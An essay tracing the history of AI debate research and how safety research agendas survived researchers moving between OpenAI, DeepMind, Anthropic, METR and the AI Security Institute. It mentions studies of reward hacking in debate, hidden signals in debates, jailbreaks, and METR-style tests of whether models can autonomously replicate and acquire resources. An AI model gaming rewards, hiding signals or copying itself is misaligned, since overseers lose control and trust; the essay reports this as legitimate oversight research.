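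Nat McAleese and Maja Trębacz, two of the paper's main authors, had worked on Sparrow and GopherCite, DeepMind projects that Irving had described as steps towards debate. They brought experience of his approach to OpenAI after he left, which makes it harder to say what OpenAI did without him.

### Why interest faded after 2020

In 2023, a reader of an online alignment forum wrote that interest in debate and amplification outside OpenAI seemed to have declined a lot in the previous three years, and asked whether obfuscated arguments were the reason.

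Leike replied that he didn't understand why the obfuscated arguments problem had changed so many people's minds. He had never seen a good reason to think debate would work for arbitrarily capable AI. He mostly wanted AI systems of roughly human ability to help with alignment research, and he didn't expect the problem to get in the way of that for a while.

Christiano agreed that there was little sign of trouble for systems only modestly better than people. He still thought debate would need major new ideas to go much further, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he doubted that the problem had changed many people's research priorities.

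Leike had another explanation, that language models hadn't been good enough. OpenAI had tried a little debate in the early days of GPT-4, but models couldn't do much beyond writing critiques. Christiano thought in hindsight that working on such methods with GPT-3 had been premature. This fits the dates at least as well as the theoretical explanation. The wave of experiments with AI debaters came in 2023 and 2024, when models had improved but there had been no progress on the problem of obfuscated arguments for the kind of debate those experiments used.

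The disagreement about obfuscated arguments also depends on what debate is for. Leike's position makes sense if debate only has to work until AI systems can take over much of the research. It's less reassuring to someone who, like Irving, wants a method that still works for superintelligence.

### DeepMind after 2023

In August 2024, eight months after Irving left, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team listed amplified oversight as one of its three big bets. The other two were interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, and testing models for dangerous abilities. The team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who counts as a member, and was growing quickly.

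DeepMind's debate work had a theoretical and an experimental side. The theorists were trying to improve on doubly-efficient debate so that the honest debater's work would depend on the length of an argument that another AI could judge, which may be far shorter than one written out for people. The experimenters had just published mixed results with weak AI judges. They thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and the judges were the problem. They planned to train judges to behave more like people, and then to train the debaters.

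A sceptical reader raised the case of an inventor who plugs a lamp into a supposed perpetual motion machine, and the lamp lights up. The inventor's opponent knows that such machines are impossible, but the boss judging the dispute doesn't know the physics. A DeepMind researcher answered that the debaters could break the claim down, for example by asking how often people have tested the conservation of energy, until they reached something the boss could check. The reader replied that the boss might not even understand what energy is. The researcher didn't expect the gap between debaters and judges to be that wide, and thought developers should align AI in stages that keep it small.

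The team kept to much of this plan. In 2025 it published theoretical work on prover-estimator debate, though with Irving and others at the AI Security Institute. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the amplified oversight effort was going into experiments with various kinds of debate, all still unpublished. They didn't mention the 2026 experiment on debate and reward hacking, so it was probably part of this unpublished work, with the paper coming out later.

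The team also studied other ways for weak supervisors to train strong AI systems. In one project, people checked whether an AI's statements were true. Evidence gathered by another AI helped them a lot, but also seeing that AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate. In another method, MONA, the supervisor rewards each step for how promising it looks rather than for its outcome, so the AI has no incentive to set up a trick that takes several steps to work, even one the supervisor would never notice.

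Debate has become less prominent in the team's work, however. Shah and Farquhar listed three highlights from the previous two years, none involving debate: keeping models' written reasoning readable, managing severe risks across Google, and planning. The team now puts more effort into changing the models that Google releases.

In a hiring post from around the same time, Google DeepMind gave debate as an example of its research on much more capable future systems. It planned to keep investing in amplified oversight because it knew of no approach other than alignment that might work at any level of ability, but it expected more of its effort to go into putting research into practice. It said "future systems" usually meant AI with roughly human intelligence that works much faster than people, not superintelligence. So DeepMind still studies how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system,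 but with a smaller gap in ability than the one that worries Irving.

### The Institute after June 2026

With Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts gone, it's unclear who leads alignment research at the Institute, or how many people there still work on debate.

The Alignment Project's grantees can carry on without Irving. But a second round of grants is unlikely in 2026, so new outside researchers may have to find funding elsewhere.

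The Institute may also struggle to replace the people who left. Irving told 80,000 Hours that talented junior staff are much easier for it to find than senior researchers. When the interviewer asked what the Institute would do in the years before superintelligence, Irving talked about testing for dangerous abilities, strengthening safeguards and advising on policy, but didn't mention debate. This is weak evidence that he didn't expect the Institute to remain a centre for debate research.

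### The three authors of the 2018 paper

Of the three people who proposed debate, only Irving kept it as a main line of work. Christiano continued to work on the same problem with a different method. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to look for an alignment algorithm that would convincingly work on paper. He thought the chance that this was possible was about even, and that most people around him were much more doubtful.

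Like Irving, Christiano later went into government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he worked on evaluating advanced models and reducing their risks at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has since joined the board and safety committee of the foundation, which controls OpenAI. MATS's *Paul Christiano* also lists him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center.

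Amodei and Irving had disagreed since about 2018 over whether good behaviour carries over to stronger models, and Amodei's path reflects that disagreement. The two had sketched their positions on a blackboard at OpenAI. Amodei was more optimistic that it would carry over, and a developer who is more confident of this has less need for a method like debate.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that there might be an "evaporative cooling effect" in how much people trust this. He seems to have meant that researchers who doubt it tend to leave AI companies, so the people who remain are more and more confident. Irving's career fits that description, but he is hardly neutral. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has also done research on debate.

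### New York University and Anthropic

Most of that research came from a group around Sam Bowman, who worked at both New York University and Anthropic. Bowman developed the group's agenda with Tamera Lanham of Anthropic. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described the agenda as a "fork" of earlier ideas, especially those in the 2018 paper, and said the group owed them a great deal.

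Bowman's judge reads the whole conversation, joins in, and practises beforehand on questions with known answers, whereas the judge in OpenAI's later debates ruled on one narrow point. Bowman's judge can also refuse to decide, and should stay at 50–50 if neither debater has made a complete case, even if one argued much better.

This lets the judge deal with obfuscated arguments by leaving them unresolved, but debate can then settle only questions whose answers people could follow in full. Bowman acknowledged this limit and noted that the original proposal had aimed to settle questions whose full arguments might be too long to write out. He thought theorists still had problems to solve before anyone could build that version.

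Ansh Radhakrishnan led Anthropic's first experiments on the agenda, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The researchers trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge, also a version of Claude 2, couldn't see. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so this time each debater wrote only an opening statement. Over 50 training steps, the debaters became more persuasive and the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

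Parrish and colleagues at New York University were testing debate by 2022, without Irving as an author. Ties to Irving were closer at Anthropic, where Amodei ran the company and Radhakrishnan thanked Irving, Leike and Amanda Askell, Irving's 2019 co-author, for their help.

Some of the 2026 authors provide better evidence that the idea can spread without its founder. Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Guan and Hou have no obvious tie to Irving. Others have clearer ties. Li and colleagues worked with Brown-Cohen, Irving's longtime collaborator, and the Alignment Project funded the work of Chen, Kalai and Xi.

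### The person or the paper?

The table lists 17 papers and reports on debate. It isn't a complete count, and it leaves out the work on critiques.

| Year | Authors or report | Subject | Employers | Irving an author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | The debate game | OpenAI | Yes |
| 2019 | Irving and Askell | The need for social scientists | OpenAI | Yes |
| 2020 | Barnes and colleagues | People debating physics | OpenAI | Yes |
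| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Obfuscated arguments | OpenAI | No |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues | Single-turn debate | Mainly New York University | No |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | People debating stories | New York University | No |
| 2023 | *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Training debaters and a judge | Anthropic | No |
| 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Doubly-efficient debate | Google DeepMind | Yes |
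| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | More persuasive AI debaters | University College London, Anthropic and others | No |
| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | Weak AI judges | Google DeepMind | No |
| 2024 | Arnesen and colleagues | Self-play | New York University | No |
| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Prover-estimator debate | Google DeepMind, AI Security Institute | Yes |
| 2025 | Buhl and colleagues | A safety case | AI Security Institute and others | Yes |
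| 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | How much a judge has to read | Google DeepMind, AI Security Institute | Yes |
| 2026 | Li and colleagues | Debate by random checks | Universities, Google DeepMind | No |
| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | Reward hacking | Google DeepMind | No |
| 2026 | Holland and colleagues | Hidden signals in honest debates | CSIRO | No |

Irving co-wrote 7 of the 17. These include every new debate protocol up to 2025, but no experimental work after the OpenAI team's 2020 write-up. The published idea seems to have been enough for other groups to start experiments. A group with access to language models can read the 2018 paper, choose some questions and hold debates. Designing better protocols takes years of work on a narrow mathematical problem, and until recently few people besides Irving and Brown-Cohen were doing it. More people began to work on it in 2026, partly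 because the Institute had published a list of problems and offered to pay people to solve them.

Irving's moves only partly explain the course of debate research. It faded at OpenAI after he left and became important at the Institute about a year after he arrived, as one would expect if it depended mainly on him. But DeepMind published only one paper on debate itself while he was there, and several after he left. Better language models probably account for much of that increase, since nobody could have run most of the later experiments in 2021.

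Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to "pick up the slack" to some degree. DeepMind did more than that. OpenAI mainly continued work on a model that finds mistakes in another model's output, which also helped it train ChatGPT.

Brown-Cohen stayed at DeepMind and kept designing debate protocols, often with Irving. At OpenAI, the two people who took over from Irving saw debate mostly as a research tool, and one of them soon left.

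## Do research agendas last better when a whole team moves?

Irving took debate to DeepMind, and later to the AI Security Institute, on his own. Other AI safety researchers have changed employers in groups. Of three well-known cases, only the evaluations team that became METR moved as a whole, and its work hardly paused. In the other two, a leader moved and then did the research largely with different people. The cases are some evidence that moving together protects an agenda, but a committed leader and a willing employer seem to matter more.

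### Interpretability: from OpenAI to Anthropic

Chris Olah studied the internal workings of neural networks at Google and then, according to Fortune (2026), led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020. One of the team's main projects, Circuits, tried to reverse engineer an image recognition network by working out what its individual parts detect and how later parts combine their outputs. A part that responds to cars, for example, might combine the outputs of parts that respond to wheels and windows.

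Olah left around the end of 2020 with Amodei and others to found Anthropic. His group there published its first major interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), on 22 December 2021. They tried to do for language models what Circuits had done for an image model. The question was the same, but they had to rethink the method considerably because language models have *attention heads*, parts that move information from one word to another, and the image model had nothing like them.

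They started with tiny models of at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and removed every component except the attention heads. In the two-layer models they found *induction heads*, which find where the current word appeared earlier and predict that the same thing will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned Chris Olah, an induction head helps the model predict "Olah" after the next "Chris". The researchers admitted making little progress on the components they removed, which make up two thirds of an ordinary language model of this type.

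Olah left OpenAI with colleagues but then built a new interpretability team. About half of the paper's 25 authors had come from OpenAI, but most of them had done other work there, such as building GPT-3. Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI in 2020 also included Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Ludwig Schubert. None of those four is an author of the paper, though Cammarata and Goh are thanked in it. The other three core researchers, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, had not been on the OpenAI team.

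In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, then an employee, wrote that most interpretability work at OpenAI had stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team were still there, but most of them had moved to other subjects. Two OpenAI executives reviewed a draft of the post, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss. Hilton also estimated that about 30 researchers at OpenAI worked on alignment, so the company still had safety staff. He thought its leaders controlled staffing but mostly let researchers choose their own directions. If so, a direction could disappear simply because the person who had chosen it left.

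OpenAI had restarted its interpretability research by May 2023, nearly two and a half years after the split. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what individual neurons in another model respond to. A model then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how well the prediction matched the real activity. Two people who had stayed at OpenAI after the split helped rebuild the work. Cammarata had the idea that began the project, and Goh was a co-author. William Saunders, who had moved over from the critiques project, devised the scoring. Posting as William S, he wrote that he later managed a team of four that released a free tool for examining language models.

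The new group soon lost people too. Saunders resigned in February 2024, and by late August at least five of the paper's ten authors had left OpenAI.

### Evaluations: from ARC to METR

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit. She had already stopped working on debate, and now studied whether an AI model is capable of causing a catastrophe. ARC Evals concentrated on *autonomous replication*, an AI's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make copies of itself.

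A typical test worked like this:

1. The researchers gave a model a task, such as installing a copy of the best open-source language model on a server, and asked for its next action.
2. If the action was safe and legal, they carried it out and sent back the result. If it could do real harm, they made up a result.
3. If the model sent an email, a researcher received it instead of the intended recipient and wrote a reply.
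4. The researchers noted where the model got stuck and made small changes to its instructions to see whether it could then succeed.

Barnes ran the project with a small staff, and it had little to do with ARC's other research. ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023, some months after announcing that it would. By then it had described the basic components of responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company commits to stricter precautions as its models become more dangerous.

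METR's first major output is hard to date because its work continued through the spin-off from ARC. In the next item in its blog index after the spin-off notice, METR asks outsiders for ideas, specifications and tested code for tasks that measure how well AI agents work on their own. METR also counts 2023 as its first full year of operation, even though it spent nearly all of that year inside ARC. Its research has since widened from whether models can copy themselves to how well they handle long tasks in general.

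ARC did not rebuild the tests after losing its evaluations team. It had little reason to, because it had started with theory and that work continued. ARC's staff page lists five full-time researchers. It names Jacob Hilton, who wrote the post about OpenAI, as president and mentions Christiano only as the founder. Christiano therefore no longer seems to be in charge, and the MATS page that calls him executive director looks out of date.

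### Superalignment: from OpenAI to Anthropic

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on much the same question as debate. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

Before the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) quoted his announcement that he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team, which would work on three subjects:

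- scalable oversight
- *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and check whether it ends up better than its supervisor
- using AI to automate alignment research

Data Phoenix reported that Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers were expected to report to Leike, so he did not have to recruit a whole team. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had since left OpenAI, including John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who joined Anthropic. The list overstates how much of the team moved together, because leaving OpenAI did not necessarily mean following Leike.

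The time to Leike's first major output at Anthropic is also unclear, but for a different reason than METR's. Some of his new staff were doing this research before he arrived, so a paper from his first year might have appeared without him. The research question stayed the same, although his team later added work on *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Its apparent successor, Mission Alignment, was disbanded in February 2026, according to a Gizmodo timeline. OpenAI still had safety teams, and when their head, Heidecke, left, the company put them under Mia Glaese, who had been first author of the Sparrow paper on Irving's team at DeepMind.

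Leike's departure may not have caused much of this. He said safety was already losing priority before he resigned, and a company that has lost interest in a subject is likely to lose the researchers who work on it and not replace them.

### The four agendas side by side

The table compares debate with the other three agendas. Its last four rows are the four tests of survival.

| | Debate | Interpretability | Evaluations | Superalignment |
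|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved? | Irving alone, to DeepMind and then the Institute | Olah, with colleagues mostly from other teams | The whole team, under Barnes | Leike, with some colleagues following |
| Time to first major output | Nearly 3 years or more at DeepMind, 13 months at the Institute | About 12 months | No break | Unclear |
| Did the new employer provide people and time? | DeepMind mostly for related work; the Institute after about a year | Yes | Yes | Yes, including an existing team |
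| Did work continue at the old employer? | OpenAI kept only critiques; DeepMind continued | Mostly stopped, restarted by 2023 | No, but ARC kept its theory | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Did people with no tie to the founder take it up? | Yes | Yes | Others run similar tests, perhaps independently | Others were already working on it |
| Is the question the same? | Yes | Yes, but about language models | Yes, but broader | Yes |

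Moving in a group didn't clearly save time. Olah's group took about as long to publish its first major interpretability paper as Irving took to publish a debate safety case after joining the Institute. The two are hard to compare, since the interpretability paper reported new experiments and the safety case was only a plan. At DeepMind, a paper on debate itself took a long time to appear, but Irving's team there published work on quotations and red teaming in 2022, which it saw as preparation.

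Outsiders have taken up interpretability more than the other agendas. By February 2023, several other groups had reproduced or extended the results on induction heads, according to an update to the paper by Elhage and colleagues. But outsiders were interested before anyone moved. In 2020, the Circuits project had an online channel with more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and around ten researchers at several institutions were working on related projects. So the agenda might have survived the split even if Olah had stopped working on it.

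### Why it helps to take colleagues

A team that has worked together knows a lot that it has never written down. The tests at ARC Evals required many small decisions, such as how to answer a model's email, or how much researchers could change the instructions before they were doing the model's work for it. Barnes's team could keep making these decisions the same way when it became METR. A researcher who left alone to start similar tests elsewhere would have had to teach these decisions to new colleagues and find out which ones mattered.

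Outside AI, Boris Groysberg and colleagues similarly found in 2008 that star financial analysts' performance fell more when they changed firms alone than when they moved with teammates.

The interpretability case is weaker evidence that agendas last better when a whole team moves. In the contribution statement for "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", Elhage and colleagues wrote that the framework grew out of a year of conversations and experiments among the paper's four main researchers, and that nobody could separate their contributions. Close collaboration was clearly important, but three of the four had not worked with the fourth, Olah, on interpretability at OpenAI. He seems to have taught them enough within a year to continue the work.

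Teams may also take fewer tools with them than one would expect. An employer normally owns the code its staff write, and that code often depends on the employer's other systems. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published on the same day as the larger paper, describes a new tool that Anthropic built for research on large models. Researchers often study a small model in an ordinary programming notebook, but a large model runs on many chips at once and doesn't fit in a notebook. Garcon lets them connect to a large model and record what happens at any point inside it, or switch off a single part to see what changes.

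Garcon needed only about 1,000 lines of code because it relied heavily on software Anthropic already had for running large models. For the same reason, its developers said it was closely tied to the company's systems. If Olah's group moved again, it would probably have to rewrite most of the tool. The group would still know what such a tool should do, which may save more time than the code itself.

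A group that sets up its own organisation also gets to choose its priorities. At DeepMind, Irving's team put much of its effort into a chatbot that the company wanted for its own reasons. The founders of Anthropic and METR had nobody above them who could redirect their research in this way. This is a good argument for founding an organisation, which is easier for a group than for one person, but moving together doesn't by itself give a team this freedom. The colleagues who followed Leike to Anthropic, for example, still depended on Anthropic's priorities.

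### Why it can help to leave colleagues behind

When more of a team leaves, fewer people remain to continue the work at the old employer. ARC could lose its evaluations team without much harm because the team had been nearly separate from the start. OpenAI had no such separation, and it spent more than two years with little interpretability research.

However, a research agenda can end even when most of the team stays. Jacob Hilton counted seven members of OpenAI's alignment team, which Irving had once led, at the time of the Anthropic split. In August 2022, four of them were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. The count doesn't reflect seniority, and Christiano, who had led the team, was one of those who left. Work on debate had nonetheless ended at OpenAI, and none of the remaining members resumed it.

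Interpretability at OpenAI followed a similar pattern. Several people stayed after Olah left, but most stopped working on it. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, debate continued after Irving left because Brown-Cohen and the company's safety team wanted to continue it. One committed successor may do more to sustain an agenda than several former team members who would rather work on something else.

People who stay may also take the research in a new direction. Anthropic's researchers worked out by hand what the parts of small models do, while Cammarata's idea was to have a strong model explain a weaker one's neurons automatically. He might have had the same idea at Anthropic, but with researchers at both companies, the field depended less on one group's judgement about which approach would work.

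A researcher who moves several times can leave colleagues in several places. Besides Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind, Irving has several former colleagues at OpenAI, including Glaese. But former colleagues don't always keep working on the agenda. Barnes went on to found an organisation that studies something else.

Irving's advice to safety researchers at AI companies favours individual moves. He told 80,000 Hours that each extra researcher at a large company adds less than the one before, so the company usually loses little when someone leaves for government or a nonprofit, but that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once. By the same reasoning, the Institute lost more when Irving and two colleagues left its small, fairly new alignment team than DeepMind had when Irving left.

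### What the comparison can't settle

Four agendas are too few to separate the effect of moving together from the effects of their other differences. METR is the only clean example of a team move, and its move was unusually easy. The team had its own leader and subject, months to prepare, and a host that had agreed to the plan. A team that left a company after a quarrel would have a harder start.

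Why researchers leave also affects what happens to their work afterwards. Leike left because he thought his employer was neglecting his subject, whereas Irving left the Institute for family reasons. If researchers tend to leave in groups when a company loses interest in their work, group departures will look more damaging than they are, because the company would have cut the work anyway.

All four agendas are also well known, because they lasted. If three researchers left a company together in 2021, failed to raise money and took unrelated jobs, their agenda would have no first major paper to date it by, and hardly anyone would remember it. The same is true of someone who moved alone and ended up working on whatever the new employer needed. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would start with every safety researcher who changed employers in a certain period and follow all of their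 projects for several years, including the ones that were abandoned.

Differences in money and computing power make the comparison even harder. Soon after Olah arrived at Anthropic, 80,000 Hours described it as a new $100 million research company. Anthropic trained its own large models, and Garcon gave the interpretability researchers access to all of them. METR had a much smaller team and needed companies' cooperation to test their models. Olah might have done just as well if he had gone alone to a company with the same models and willingness to fund his work. Leike's move to Anthropic is fairly close to that case, but nobody can yet separate his contribution from that of the people already there.

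Debate may have survived Irving's moves partly because so much of it is theory. Irving and Brown-Cohen designed the prover-estimator protocol while working for different employers, which would have been much harder if they had needed to share a large model and the software to train it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described three ways to study superintelligence before it exists. Researchers can experiment on the strongest current models, design small experiments that capture one obstacle, or prove things about a mathematical model. Only the first requires working at an AI company or getting help from one.

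The publication record fits this explanation. Irving took the theory with him to the Institute, while the largest experiment on training with debate took place at Google DeepMind, which had the models. Interpretability fits it less well. It is an experimental subject, but Olah's group began at Anthropic with models small enough for a university to train, and only later needed the company's largest ones. An experimental agenda may therefore be able to restart almost anywhere but still need a rich employer to go further. Resolution, which plans no large training runs, will provide another test. If theory is easier to move, Resolution should produce new debate protocols well before convincing experiments with them.
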